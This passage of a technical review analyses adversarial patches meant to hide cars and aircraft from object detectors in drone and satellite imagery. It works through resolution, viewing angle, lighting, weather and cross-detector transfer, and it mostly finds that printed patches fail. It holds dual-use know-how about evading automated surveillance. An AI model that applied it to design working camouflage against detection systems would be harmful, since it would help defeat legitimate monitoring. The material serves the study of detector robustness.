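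They had also measured how their printer changes colours, whereas Du and colleagues relied on a general list of printable colours. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. The typical difference between the requested and printed colour was 14.4 on a standard scale of perceived difference, where one unit is roughly the smallest difference a person can see. The printed colours were also 46% less vivid on average, so a patch that depends on saturated colours will look much duller when printed. Surprisingly, restricting the optimiser to the measured colours did not consistently weaken the patches. In simulated images, the restricted patches were stronger against three of six networks that label every pixel, and weaker against two of four object detectors.

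No printed decal succeeded. For an experiment with no successes in $n$ attempts, the highest success rate compatible with the result at a significance level $\alpha$ is

$$p_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

Shrestha and colleagues report an upper limit of 0.133 on the success rate, which corresponds to 21 failures in 21 attempts at the usual 0.05 level. Their simulation had predicted a rate of 0.121, just below that limit. If that prediction were right, 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7% of the time. The trial therefore casts doubt on the simulated rate without ruling it out, but it practically rules out a rate as high as one in three.

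Even in simulation, the optimised decals had little effect on object detectors. RetinaNet, whose weights the optimiser had used, missed 5.3% of the vehicles it had previously found when they carried an optimised decal, and 3.4% when they carried an ordinary decal of the same size. Across the four detectors, the optimised decal raised the miss rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the ordinary one. Unlike the Adelaide patches, the decals had to resemble a plausible printed design, and this may have greatly weakened the attack.

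Shrestha and colleagues read two other papers, the RAND trial and Woo and Lee's, as agreeing with their results. Woo and Lee's figures for printed patches come from the Adelaide trial, which Du and colleagues had presented as a success. Shrestha and colleagues also argue that repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent, and they calculate the confidence intervals in their simulation by vehicle instead of by picture. Counted that way, the Adelaide trial has a sample of three vehicles and the Mojave trial a sample of one.

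## Altitude, image resolution and viewing angle

The scale-model trials work only because a detector receives pixels, with no direct measure of physical size. The number of pixels a patch covers depends on the camera's height, lens, sensor and viewing angle, and on how software processes the image before detection.

### From height to ground sample distance

For a camera pointing straight down from height $h$, with a lens of focal length $F$ and sensor pixels of width $p$, the ground sample distance is

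$$g = \frac{h\,p}{F}$$

Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera close to that of a small consumer drone, with pixels 0.00482 millimetres wide and a focal length of 3.43 millimetres. Its ground sample distance is 5.6 centimetres per pixel at a height of 40 metres and 17 at 120 metres. Ground sample distance is proportional to height and inversely proportional to focal length. The street camera in Adelaide had a 15 to 45 millimetre zoom lens, so its ground sample distance could vary by a factor of three from the same tenth floor.

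The detector often works from a coarser picture than the camera took. Woo and Lee pad each image to a square and shrink it to 256 by 256 pixels before running YOLOv3. The Adelaide drone carried a 24-millimetre lens on a sensor about 24 millimetres wide, so a frame taken from 60 metres covers ground about 60 metres wide. If that whole frame were shrunk to 256 pixels wide, each pixel would cover about 23 centimetres, and the roof sheet would span about five pixels by four.

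The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the patch's size in the Mojave footage. If the drone's lens was as wide as the simulated one, a 1,920-pixel-wide frame from 122 metres covered about 220 metres, or 11 centimetres per pixel. The 1.2-metre paper square would then have spanned about 11 pixels, whereas the smaller patch was 160 pixels wide during optimisation. *Empirical Evaluation* reports that one of the 22 videos was in 4K, which would have made the square about 21 pixels wide.

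### What a pixel keeps of the pattern

Each pixel records roughly the average colour of the square of ground beneath it. With $P(x,y)$ for the colour at a point on the ground, the pixel's colour is

$$c = \frac{1}{g^2}\iint_{g\times g} P(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

The Adelaide roof patch is 200 by 160 pixels, so the optimiser set 96,000 values, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In an image at 15 centimetres per pixel, the printed sheet spans only 8 by 6 pixels, which hold 144 values. At 30 centimetres per pixel, as in xView, it spans 4 by 3 pixels, which hold 36. Pixels on the sheet's edge also mix its colours with the car's paint, and at 30 centimetres only about five pixels, on average, lie wholly on the sheet.

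The table gives the calculated sizes, in image pixels, of the two Adelaide designs and of square patches a tenth as wide as an aircraft's wingspan.

| Patch | Size on the ground | 15 cm per pixel | 30 cm per pixel | 81 cm per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet | 1.19 × 0.84 m | 7.9 × 5.6 | 4.0 × 2.8 | 1.5 × 1.0 |
| Ground strip | 3.2 × 0.2 m | 21 × 1.3 | 11 × 0.7 | 4.0 × 0.2 |
| Fighter, 10 m wingspan | 1 m square | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
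| Airliner, 36 m wingspan | 3.6 m square | 24 | 12 | 4.4 |
| Large airliner, 60 m wingspan | 6 m square | 40 | 20 | 7.4 |

The ground strip is narrower than one pixel at a resolution of 30 centimetres, so every pixel that covers it also covers some road. If the strip is red (RGB 0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and the road is grey (0.30, 0.30, 0.30), a pixel centred on the strip is two thirds strip and one third road, and records (0.63, 0.17, 0.17). If the strip is centred on the boundary between two pixels, each is only one third strip and records a duller (0.47, 0.23, 0.23).

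How much of a pattern survives depends on the size of its shapes. For smooth light and dark stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ metres, averaging over pixels of width $g$ leaves this share of the contrast:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi g/\lambda)}{\pi g/\lambda}$$

Stripes that repeat every 60 centimetres keep 90% of their contrast at 15 centimetres per pixel and 64% at 30. Stripes that repeat every 40 centimetres keep 78% and 30% at the same resolutions. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the pixels are also too far apart to capture the 40-centimetre stripes correctly, so the image shows false stripes that repeat every 1.2 metres. A real lens blurs the image further.

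Speckle therefore disappears from the image, leaving only broad areas of colour. At 15 centimetres per pixel, a random-noise sheet with the same grid as the Adelaide roof patch produces image pixels that differ from mid-grey by only about 0.01, while an optimised patch with blotches 30 centimetres wide still shows a pattern.

Shrestha and colleagues built this limit into the optimisation. For a patch with $R$ grid pixels along a side of $s$ metres, they compute how many grid pixels fall within one image pixel:

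$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

Their decal has 256 grid pixels over 2 metres, so at 5.6 centimetres per image pixel, each image pixel spans $\rho = 7.2$ grid pixels. They blur the pattern by a matching amount before pasting it in, so the optimiser cannot use detail too fine for a camera at that height to record. For the Adelaide sheet at 15 centimetres per image pixel, $\rho$ is 25 along the sheet's length.

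A larger target has room for a more detailed patch. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a car is 15 pixels long and a fighter is 50, which is enough for a detector to find either. But a patch a tenth as wide as the fighter's wingspan is barely three pixels across, while one in the same proportion to a large airliner is 20. As the camera climbs, the patch still covers the same share of the target, but its pattern disappears long before the target becomes too small to detect.

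### Tests at several heights

In *EVD4UAV*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2024) labelled 90,886 vehicles in images that a small drone took almost straight down from 50, 70 and 90 metres, over roads, car parks and housing in California and Ohio. They digitally pasted patches onto the vehicles, 50 pixels wide at 50 metres, 40 at 70 metres and 30 at 90 metres. A patch of constant physical size would have shrunk to 36 and 28 pixels at the two greater heights, so the widths used roughly match a single patch seen from all three. The figures below are AP for vehicles, with each patch tested on the detector it was optimised against. DETR is a detector built on a transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another.

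| Detector and patch | 50 m | 70 m | 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, random noise | 93.0% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Faster R-CNN, optimised | 17.5% | 29.0% | 51.1% |
| DETR, random noise | 93.8% | 91.7% | 90.1% |
| DETR, optimised | 50.7% | 73.9% | 87.5% |
| YOLOv8, random noise | 95.3% | 95.8% | 98.0% |
| YOLOv8, optimised | 33.7% | 10.0% | 74.5% |

All three attacks were weakest at 90 metres, and at that height the patch was hardly better than noise against DETR. More than half of the labelled vehicles are in the 90-metre images, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the cause. The decline with altitude was not steady, however, as the patch worked best against YOLOv8 at 70 metres.

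Sun and colleagues then shrank the YOLOv8 patch without optimising it again. At 90 metres, AP rose from 74.5% with a 30-pixel patch to 98.6% with a 20-pixel one, no lower than with random noise. At 70 metres, the same reduction raised AP from 39.9% to 99.0%. The patch may have lost part of its effect because it was used at a size it was not optimised for, as in the TNO size test. Pixel count is also not the only factor, because the 30-pixel patch left AP at 84.2% from 50 metres, where it covered a smaller share of each car. During optimisation, Sun and colleagues also resized the images to each detector's default input, normally 640 pixels for YOLOv8. At that size, their 1,920-pixel frames shrink to a third of their width, and the 20-pixel patch to about seven pixels.

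Shrestha and colleagues rendered a decal 2 metres square on vehicles in a simulated city, so its physical size stayed fixed. The network they tested most thoroughly labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and they counted the attack as a success when the area the network labelled no longer overlapped the vehicle enough. With the camera nearly overhead, the decal succeeded in 69% of views from 19 to 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40, 7% from 40 to 50 and 4% from 50 to 63.

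They attribute this to lost detail, but most of the decline happens below 40 metres, where little detail should be lost because the optimiser had already blurred the pattern to suit that height. Even at 63 metres the decal is at least 22 pixels wide, far larger in the image than the Adelaide sheet at 15 centimetres per pixel. Something else must change with height, perhaps how much of the vehicle and its surroundings the network can relate to the decal at once. Each of the four rates is based on 55 to 68 views of only three vehicles.

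These simulations give no comparable curve for detectors, because the decals hardly affected them at any height. In the photographs of die-cast models, only one decal hid a vehicle. It did so at the closest camera position, equivalent to less than 19 metres, where the score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Shrestha and colleagues excluded this result from their success-rate limit because it was outside the simulated range of heights.

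### Oblique views

A flat roof seen from an angle $\theta$ away from vertical appears $\cos\theta$ times as long, along the direction of view, as it does from directly above. The apparent length of a roof patch in that direction therefore falls to 71% at 45 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and 34% at 70 degrees.

A drone that stays at the same height and tilts its camera to look at a car 45 degrees off to the side is also farther from it, by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$. Each pixel then covers more ground, so the patch shrinks by $\cos^2\theta$ along the view and by $\cos\theta$ across it. Its area in pixels falls by

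$$\cos^3\theta$$

which is 0.35 at 45 degrees. The Adelaide sheet, 8 by 6 pixels from directly overhead at 15 centimetres per pixel, would be about 4 by 4 with its long side along the view. This does not apply to a car near the edge of a picture taken straight down. A level roof is parallel to the sensor there, and an ideal lens draws it at the same scale as in the centre.

When the camera views the car at an angle, the sides also come into view, and they carry no patch. On a box-shaped car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 wide and 1.5 high, a roof patch that covers 12% of the visible surface from directly above would cover less than 7% from the side at 45 degrees.

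In the simulated city, the decal's success rate fell from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to 17% at 20 to 30 degrees, 4% at 40 to 50 degrees and zero beyond 60. Shrestha and colleagues had optimised the decal only on views within 8 degrees of vertical, so most of these angles were outside that range. The drop also combines the effects of foreshortening and distance, since at 70 degrees a camera 60 metres up is 175 metres from the car. The four detectors again showed no clear trend, and the decal's success rate against them was between 0% and 11% at every angle.

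None of the printed trials reports scores by angle, not even the one in which Lian and colleagues photographed model aircraft from several directions.

### What the camera and video compression remove

The averaging formula describes an ideal sensor. In most colour cameras, each sensor pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and the camera fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels, so fine colour detail is partly estimated. The camera's software then reduces noise, which can smooth away weak texture, and sharpens edges. Woo and Lee cite Wei and colleagues, who found that such processing differs enough between cameras to affect how consistently a printed patch works.

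Video usually stores brightness for every pixel but colour only once for every block of two by two pixels. At 30 centimetres per pixel, the roof sheet therefore has about two colour values along its length and one or two across. Compression then divides the frame into blocks, describes each as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the weak fine ones. A patch should survive this best if it uses large shapes that differ in brightness, and worst if its areas differ mainly in colour.

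No study discussed here measures how compression affects a printed patch. Du and colleagues and the RAND team both ran detectors on video, so their results include any effect of compression but don't isolate it. A simple test would be to save the same footage at several compression levels and run each version through the same detector.

### Fine noise added after the camera

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf tested at TNO how sensitive an attack is to a target's distance and type. What they call a patch is faint noise that software adds to the whole recorded frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. They did not print anything. They used visible-light and infrared videos of nine military and civilian vehicles driving in circles, 1 to 4.5 kilometres from the camera. The videos aren't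 aerial, and the height of each bounding box in the visible-light video was calculated from the vehicle's height, which fits a camera looking from the side.

They optimised the noise on daytime infrared video from 1,500 metres and tested it at seven other distances against YOLOv3. On average it lowered mAP from 0.55 to 0.07. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and the optimised noise with its pixels shuffled lowered mAP only to 0.46. The reduction ranged from 78% at 2,500 metres to 100% at 4,500 metres, where the detector's mAP was only 0.10 even without the noise. The abstract gives a median reduction above 95%, but the median of the seven results is 90%.

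Van Lier and colleagues found that noise optimised on two vehicle types lowered mAP for the other seven by 94% to 100% in daytime infrared. In visible light, it lowered mAP by 75% on average, but by only 55% for one armoured personnel carrier. Every vehicle drove in a circle, so the tests cover many orientations, but they do not report results for each one.

The noise can work at so many distances because it always reaches the detector at full resolution. It stays the same size in the frame as the vehicle drives away, whereas a printed pattern shrinks with the vehicle. Van Lier and colleagues note that a camera's optics could normally keep such fine detail out of a recording. Their attacker must therefore have access to the video stream. The result isn't evidence that a printed pattern would work over the same range of distances.

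### Satellite images

None of the studies discussed here reports a printed patch photographed by a satellite. Du and colleagues conclude that their results show a threat to networks that process satellite imagery, but their cameras were 40 and 60 metres up. The digital tests on satellite images are no substitute for photographing a printed patch from orbit, because the software sets how many pixels the patch covers.

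Based on the table above, patches on cars look doubtful at satellite resolution. A roof sheet that spans 4 by 3 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel would cover about one pixel in a Gaofen-2 image, and the atmosphere would also reduce its contrast. A patch on a large airliner would still be 20 pixels wide at 30 centimetres per pixel, comparable to the patches that worked on aircraft in image files. However, the printed sheet would be six metres wide, much larger than any used in the printed trials discussed here.

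## Sunlight, shadow and weather

The colours a camera records from a patch depend on the light falling on the patch and the air between it and the camera. Du et al. and the RAND team filmed their printed patches only in sun and shade. Almost all the aerial studies' results on rain, snow and fog come from photographs altered with software.

### What light and weather do to a printed colour

A simple model covers most of the effects. For one colour channel, let $R$ be the share of light that the ink reflects and $L$ the light that falls on it. Glare, $g$, is light that bounces off the surface without taking on the ink's colour. Of all this light, a share $t$ gets through the air, and haze adds its own brightness $A$. With $e$ for the camera's exposure, the pixel records

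$$c = \min\big\{1,\ e\,[\,t\,(L R + g) + (1-t)\,A\,]\big\}$$

The minimum is there because a sensor pixel cannot record more than its maximum, here 1. (These are amounts of light. Image files store them on a curve that lifts dark tones, which changes the numbers but not their order.)

Strong light does the most damage to a patch when it pushes pixels to their maximum value of 1.0, which photographers call clipping. At twice the exposure, a yellow ink (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) and an orange ink beside it (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) are both recorded as (1.0, 1.0, 0.4), and the boundary between them vanishes. Halving the light darkens both colours but keeps them distinct.

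In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) filmed a printed patch indoors, next to a cup, a bottle, a tennis racket and a few other objects. The patch was made with Lee and Kolter's method. They fixed the camera's exposure and varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux. Dimming the room hardly affected the patch, but in bright light the image clipped and the detector did as well as it did without the patch. When they changed the picture's brightness in software instead, the patch worked equally well at every level. Automatic exposure would avoid some of this clipping, but it usually sets one exposure for the whole frame, so a pale patch in full sun on dark asphalt can still clip.

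Coloured light is harder to simulate in software. Schack and colleagues also lit the scene with a colour-changing bulb, and the patch failed under light from blue to magenta. Shifting the photograph's hue in software caused only slight disturbances, and in a different part of the colour range. They then trained a small network to find the brightness, contrast, hue and saturation settings that best matched a photograph taken under the coloured bulb. The detector's mAP was 0.40 on the real photograph and 0.14 on the software version, so the simulation greatly overstated the patch's effect.

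This is probably because coloured light multiplies each of the ink's colour channels, while a software hue shift rotates the hue. Blue light of (0.2, 0.2, 1.0) on a red ink of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives (0.16, 0.02, 0.10), which is nearly black, but rotating the same red to blue gives a vivid (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Daylight never gets as blue as that bulb, though open shade is also bluish because most of its light comes from the sky. The patch in this experiment was also a kind that attracts false detection boxes, so the result applies only loosely to a hiding patch on a car roof.

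Glare adds the same amount to every channel, which pushes colours toward white. With $g = 0.5$, the camera records the red ink as (1.0, 0.6, 0.6), a pale pink. In the Mojave, glare and dust altered the patch's pixels, and *Empirical Evaluation* lists lighting and scale as possible causes of the failure there.

Haze and fog multiply the difference between any two colours by the factor $t$, which falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists usually define visibility as the distance at which 2% of the contrast is left. In even fog with a visibility of 200 metres, a patch therefore keeps 46% of its contrast when seen from a height of 40 metres, 31% from 60 metres and 9% from 122 metres. The car under it fades by the same factor, so fog weakens the detector as well as the patch.

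Rain combines several of these effects. The drops obscure and blur the scene, the sky is darker, and wet surfaces are darker and shinier than dry ones.

### How the studies simulate weather

Du and colleagues pasted the patch into a photograph and then ran the whole picture through Automold, a public software library made for altering pictures of roads. It changed the sun's brightness or added snow, rain, fog or autumn leaves. Woo and Lee describe their version in more detail. For every image the program picks one of seven cases with equal probability:

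| Case | What the program does to the whole patched image |
|---|---|
| Brighter | multiplies lightness by a random factor between 1 and 2 |
| Darker | multiplies lightness by a random factor between 0 and 1 |
| Snow | picks a random lightness threshold and multiplies every darker pixel by 2.5 |
| Rain | draws grey streaks, blurs the image and cuts lightness by 30% |
| Fog | overlays half-transparent white circles and blurs the image |
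| Autumn | shifts the hue of some small blocks to autumn colours |
| None | leaves the image as it is |

Since the effect covers patch and street alike, it is closer to real weather than altering the patch alone.

The simulated weather is still a rough imitation. Real snow covers a sheet of paper whatever its colours are, but the simulated snow depends on how dark each pixel already is. With the threshold at 150 on a lightness scale of 0 to 255, a patch area at 140 goes past the maximum and presumably turns white, while a slightly lighter area at 160 stays grey, so light and dark swap within the pattern. The rain streaks run nearly straight down the picture, as they would for a camera on the ground. For a camera that points straight down, the drops fall along the line of sight and should look like dots or short marks pointing to the centre. None of the seven cases adds glare or the edge of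 a shadow.

Both papers average their results over all the simulated weather. Nobody can tell from them whether fog hurts a patch more than snow does.

### Training with simulated weather

Du and colleagues found that simulating weather such as rain and fog during optimisation made their patches less effective, even on test images with simulated weather. For the street scene, they trained one roof patch with the usual random changes of size, angle and colour, and another with simulated weather added. On ordinary test images, the average objectness reduction rate (AORR) was 0.712 for the patch trained without weather and 0.602 for the one trained with it. On test images with simulated weather, the figures were 0.615 and 0.558. In the car park, they were 0.878 and 0.856 on ordinary images, and 0.768 and 0.693 in simulated weather. Du and colleagues therefore left weather out when training the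 strips placed around the car, and printed only patches trained without it. They call the result curious and leave it for others to explain.

This result is odd because, as in Woo and Lee's runs without the smoothness term, the optimiser could have chosen the other run's pattern, which scored better even in the simulated weather used for training. Either the search failed to find that pattern, or the loss rewards something other than a high AORR.

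Woo and Lee favour the explanation that the optimiser failed to find a strong patch when trained with weather effects. Fog, rain and strong brightness changes alter the edges and colours of the entire image, so the gradients from different kinds of weather point in different directions and partly cancel. The weather also blurs or hides the patch in many training rounds, and those rounds do little to improve it. The weather-trained patches in Adelaide were visibly dimmer, which may be another reason. A dim pattern is less likely to clip when the program doubles the lightness, but it may be weaker in ordinary weather.

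The loss may also matter, because it contains only the highest objectness score in each image, while AORR averages over every car the detector found. A patch can therefore do well on the loss but poorly on AORR.

### Two measures that disagree

Woo and Lee repeated the comparison on the same street with three layouts and reported mAP alongside AORR. Stronger attacks raise AORR and lower mAP.

| Layout and test images | AORR, trained without weather | AORR, trained with weather | mAP, trained without weather | mAP, trained with weather |
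|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof sheet, ordinary | 72.6% | 53.8% | 5.98% | 4.10% |
| Roof sheet, simulated weather | 64.1% | 54.4% | 7.07% | 6.38% |
| Three strips, ordinary | 85.5% | 79.4% | 7.46% | 4.93% |
| Three strips, simulated weather | 78.0% | 71.8% | 9.52% | 6.57% |
| Two side strips, ordinary | 67.4% | 66.5% | 10.85% | 5.54% |
| Two side strips, simulated weather | 62.4% | 59.4% | 13.50% | 12.28% |

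The patch trained without weather is stronger in all six rows by AORR but weaker in all six by mAP. Woo and Lee write that training without weather "consistently outperforms" training with it and that the mAP figures agree with AORR, but their table marks the weather-trained patches as the best on mAP.

The two measures can disagree because AORR averages the drop in each car's score, while mAP depends on how the cars rank against the false alarms. Suppose ten cars each score 0.90 without a patch, and 90 false alarms each score 0.45. One patch lowers eight of the cars to 0.05 and the other two to 0.80. A second patch lowers all ten to 0.35. The first patch has the higher AORR, but the second reduces mAP more because it ranks every car below the false alarms.

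| | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| AORR | 78% | 61% |
| Cars found at a threshold of 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Average precision | about 25% | about 6% |

The first patch has the better average, but the second hides every car. Lowering a car's score from 0.35 to 0.05 raises AORR considerably but makes no difference to an operator whose detector discards everything below 0.5. The weather-trained patches may have behaved like the second patch, with smaller but more even reductions. Misplaced boxes could have the same effect, because a confident box that covers only part of a car can count as a surviving detection in AORR but counts as both a miss and a false alarm in mAP.

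This doesn't make mAP a better measure than AORR. Someone who wants to hide a car needs to know how often its score stays below the detection threshold, and neither paper reports this for the two kinds of training.

The mAP evidence is also weak. The six rows come from only three pairs of patches, each tested twice, and if weather training made no difference, all three pairs would still differ in the same direction one time in four. Most of the gaps are under three points. Du and colleagues plotted precision against recall for the same kind of detector on the same street, and report that the patch trained *without* weather did better on average precision, as it did on their AORR.

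The AORR result has more support, since all five pairs of patches across the two papers differ in the same direction. But the tests in simulated weather are noisy. Random strips, which involve no optimisation, had an AORR of 29% in Du and colleagues' weather test and 11% in Woo and Lee's, although the two papers differ by less than five points for random roof sheets. In those tests, the gaps between the two kinds of training are all below ten points. The only large gap is for the roof sheet on ordinary images, 11 points in the first paper and 19 in the second.

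I therefore think nobody has shown a consistent benefit from this kind of weather training across measures and papers. The stronger claim, that it makes patches worse at hiding cars, rests on one measure that doesn't count hidden cars.

### Weather weakens the detector too

Simulated weather lowered the mAP of Woo and Lee's detector from 56.2% to 34.2% even without a patch, which left less for a patch to remove. The roof patch trained without weather lowered mAP by 50 points on ordinary images and by 27 in simulated weather.

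The optimised sheet lowered mAP by 14 points more than a random sheet of the same size on ordinary images, and by 9 points more in simulated weather. The margin fell from 20 points to 8 for the three strips, and from 29 to 15 for the two side strips. Simulated weather therefore reduced the optimised pattern's advantage over a random one by roughly 35% to 60%.

A low mAP under a patch in fog is hard to interpret without the detector's mAP measured in the same fog without the patch. If the detector already misses half the cars in bad weather, the patch did not cause those misses.

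### Weather training with a better simulation

Work on cars seen from closer to the ground suggests that simulation quality matters. *RAUCA* (2024) covers an entire car, rather than a patch of it, with an optimised pattern. The training images come from CARLA, a driving simulator, and show 16 weather conditions that combine four sun heights with four fog densities.

During optimisation, a program draws the pattern onto the car in each scene. The standard program uses its own light source, so the car looks the same in fog as in sunshine. *RAUCA* adds a network that takes an image of a white car in the same scene and produces two maps, one that multiplies the drawn colours and one that is added to them. The first corresponds roughly to the light $L$ in the formula above, and the second to the haze and glare.

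Weather training made the attack slightly worse with the standard tool but better with the added network. According to *RAUCA*, the standard tool puts a brightly lit car in front of a foggy background, and optimising on such pictures makes the pattern less effective. This can't be what went wrong in Adelaide, where the weather covered car, patch and street alike. But the result shows that weather training can help or hurt, depending on how the program draws the weather.

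The same study tested printed patterns on 1:12 scale models against the YOLOv3 detector. The figures are average precision (AP) for the car. ACTIVE is an earlier camouflage method whose training did not include varied weather.

| | Noon | Afternoon | Night | Artificial fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ACTIVE | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| *RAUCA* | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

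The weather-trained pattern had its clearest lead at night and fell behind in fog, which was made with a smoke machine. The fog results are weak evidence for or against any pattern, because another camouflage in the same test gave an AP of 0.79, higher than the plain car's. A pattern that covers part of a car probably doesn't make it easier to detect in fog. More likely, the smoke was thinner in some photographs than in others, and the researchers found this hard to control.

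### Sun and shade on the printed patches

Only Du and colleagues report separate aerial results for printed patches in sun and shade. They filmed two parked cars on the street with a sheet on the roof, each once in the sun and once in the shade. The light made no difference for the grey car. The white car kept 0.285 of its detection score in the sun and 0.197 in the shade, so the patch worked better in the shade. This is what one would expect if bright sun washes out the pattern, as happened indoors, but the difference appeared in only one of the two cars.

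Even this is uncertain, because the baseline video is only 21 seconds long and is unlikely to show each car parked in both sun and shade. If shade alone lowers the white car's score by 20%, using a shaded baseline would raise the fraction of the score left by the patch from 0.197 to 0.246 and remove about half of the difference between sun and shade.

The car park tests can't separate the effect of sunlight from the effect of the car, because the blue car, whose score fell most, stood in the shade and the other two stood in the sun. Sunlight may make the patch much less effective, or the patch may work better on blue cars. Sunlight can't be the full explanation, though, because on the street the white car also stood in the sun and kept only 0.285, with a patch made for that site.

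### Shadows that cross the patch

A car is often partly in shadow, which may weaken a patch more than full sun or full shade. Suppose the shaded part gets a fifth of the light. Two neighbouring colours that reflect 0.6 and 0.4 differ by 0.2 in the sun, but the first colour drops from 0.6 to 0.12 at the shadow's edge. That edge is then the strongest line on the patch, and it isn't part of the optimised pattern. A roof patch that spans eight pixels by six leaves little room for the rest of the pattern to compensate.

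Such shadows are common. The tip of a 10-metre shadow moves roughly 2.6 metres an hour, so it takes about half an hour to cross a roof sheet 1.19 metres long. When a car drives under a tree at 30 kilometres per hour, the sheet crosses the shadow's edge in less than four frames of video.

Du and colleagues did not optimise their patch for shadows that cover only part of it. Their random changes to the patch shift the brightness of the whole sheet, and the simulated weather darkens the whole picture. Woo and Lee list moving shadows, and patches partly hidden by trees or buildings, among the effects they did not test, and none of the other aerial studies discussed here tests them either.

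The Adelaide footage of moving cars, which Du and colleagues label as both sun and shade, comes closest to testing whether shadow edges weaken the patch. The white car kept as much of its detection score while driving as when parked in the sun, and the grey car kept somewhat more. If shadow edges weaken the patch, the score should jump in the few frames where one crosses the roof, but averages over a whole video would hide that.

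## Whether a patch works on detectors it was not made for

In most of the tests described so far, researchers tried a patch on the network they had used to optimise it, so their results describe the worst case for a defender. People on the ground rarely know which detector will analyse the footage, so a patch should ideally work on every type, as Adhikari and colleagues write.

A patch's practical value depends on how well it works on detectors it was not made for. Suppose an operator is equally likely to run any of four detectors, and a patch hides 90% of aircraft from the one it was made for and 10% from each of the other three. On average it hides 30%, although the paper introducing it would report 90%.

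An attacker without the detector's weights can sometimes probe it instead. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that submits trial images and uses the returned scores to adjust the patch's position, texture and size. The attack suppressed 77.5% of detections on YOLOv5, 89.7% on Faster R-CNN and 59.1% on YOLOS, a transformer detector. But probing takes many queries, which are costly and easily raise alarms, according to *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). If the operator processes footage on a closed system, the attacker gets no scores at all. The attacker can then only optimise the patch on a stand-in detector, called a surrogate, and hope that the real one is similar.

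### Three ways in which detectors differ

Papers often report "black-box" results without separating three kinds of difference between the surrogate and the real detector.

- Architecture: the networks compute their scores in different ways, as YOLO and Faster R-CNN do.
- Training data: the networks have the same design but learned from different images, so their weights differ.
- Version: the networks belong to one family but differ in release or size, such as YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, or the small and large models of YOLOv5.

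A real operator's detector may differ from the surrogate in all three. Retraining a detector against patches also changes its weights, so an attacker with an old copy no longer has a white-box attack.

A simple calculation shows why patches transfer at all. Let $g_A$ be the gradient of detector A's score for an aircraft with respect to the patch's pixels, and $g_B$ the same for detector B. One small optimisation step of size $\eta$ against A changes B's score by about

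$$\Delta s_B \approx -\eta\; g_A\cdot g_B$$

For example, a patch of three pixels might have gradients $g_A = (2, 1, 0)$ for detector A's score and $g_B = (1, -1, 3)$ for detector B's. Changing the pixels by $-0.01g_A$ lowers A's score by 0.05 and B's by 0.01. If $g_A\cdot g_B$ were zero, B's score would not change, and if it were negative, the step would make the aircraft easier for B to detect. Detectors that have learned similar features should have similar gradients.

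Lian and colleagues found that patches made for similar detectors, such as the four larger YOLOv5 models, look alike, while patches made for YOLO, Faster R-CNN and a transformer detector have clearly different styles.

### Ten detectors trained on the same images

In the AP-PA benchmark, the largest aerial test of transfer, Lian and colleagues tried each of ten patches on each of ten detectors. The detectors include one-stage convolutional models (YOLO and SSD), a two-stage convolutional model (Faster R-CNN), and a transformer (Swin). All ten were trained on DOTA, so the test covers differences in architecture and version but not in training data.

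The table shows how many percentage points AP fell when patches were laid on the aircraft, compared with random-noise squares. Each row is a patch, and each column is a detector it was tested on. Bold figures are white-box results.

| Patch made for | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | v5n | v5s | v5m | v5l | v5x | Faster R-CNN | SSD | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | **88** | 29 | 15 | 22 | 16 | 18 | 18 | 13 | 28 | 3 |
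| YOLOv3 | 75 | **36** | 20 | 29 | 22 | 24 | 21 | 46 | 47 | 6 |
| YOLOv5n | 30 | 7 | **11** | 10 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 44 | 36 | 8 |
| YOLOv5s | 85 | 30 | 17 | **32** | 21 | 23 | 20 | 28 | 38 | 5 |
| YOLOv5m | 81 | 28 | 16 | 28 | **23** | 21 | 18 | 27 | 34 | 5 |
| YOLOv5l | 83 | 30 | 17 | 28 | 22 | **25** | 21 | 25 | 35 | 5 |
| YOLOv5x | 85 | 29 | 17 | 30 | 21 | 22 | **23** | 26 | 35 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 80 | 18 | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 12 | **49** | 41 | 9 |
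| SSD | 67 | 23 | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 50 | **51** | 10 |
| Swin | 28 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 52 | 42 | **15** |

The abstract reports a black-box drop of up to 85.48%. That matches the YOLOv5x patch on YOLOv2 (94.19 − 8.71), the largest of 90 black-box results. The median drop is 21 points, or 18 if YOLOv2 is left out. Only nine results exceed 50 points, and seven of those are on YOLOv2, the oldest YOLO model in the test. The smallest drop is 3 points, for the patch made for YOLOv2, the easiest detector to fool, when used on Swin, the hardest.

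Lian and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how robust the target detector is. The columns do differ more than the rows, but a small drop can mean two things. Either the patch did not carry over, or no patch works well on that detector. Dividing by the white-box result separates them. With $D_{A\to B}$ for the drop that a patch made for A causes on B,

$$R_{A\to B} = \frac{D_{A\to B}}{D_{B\to B}}$$

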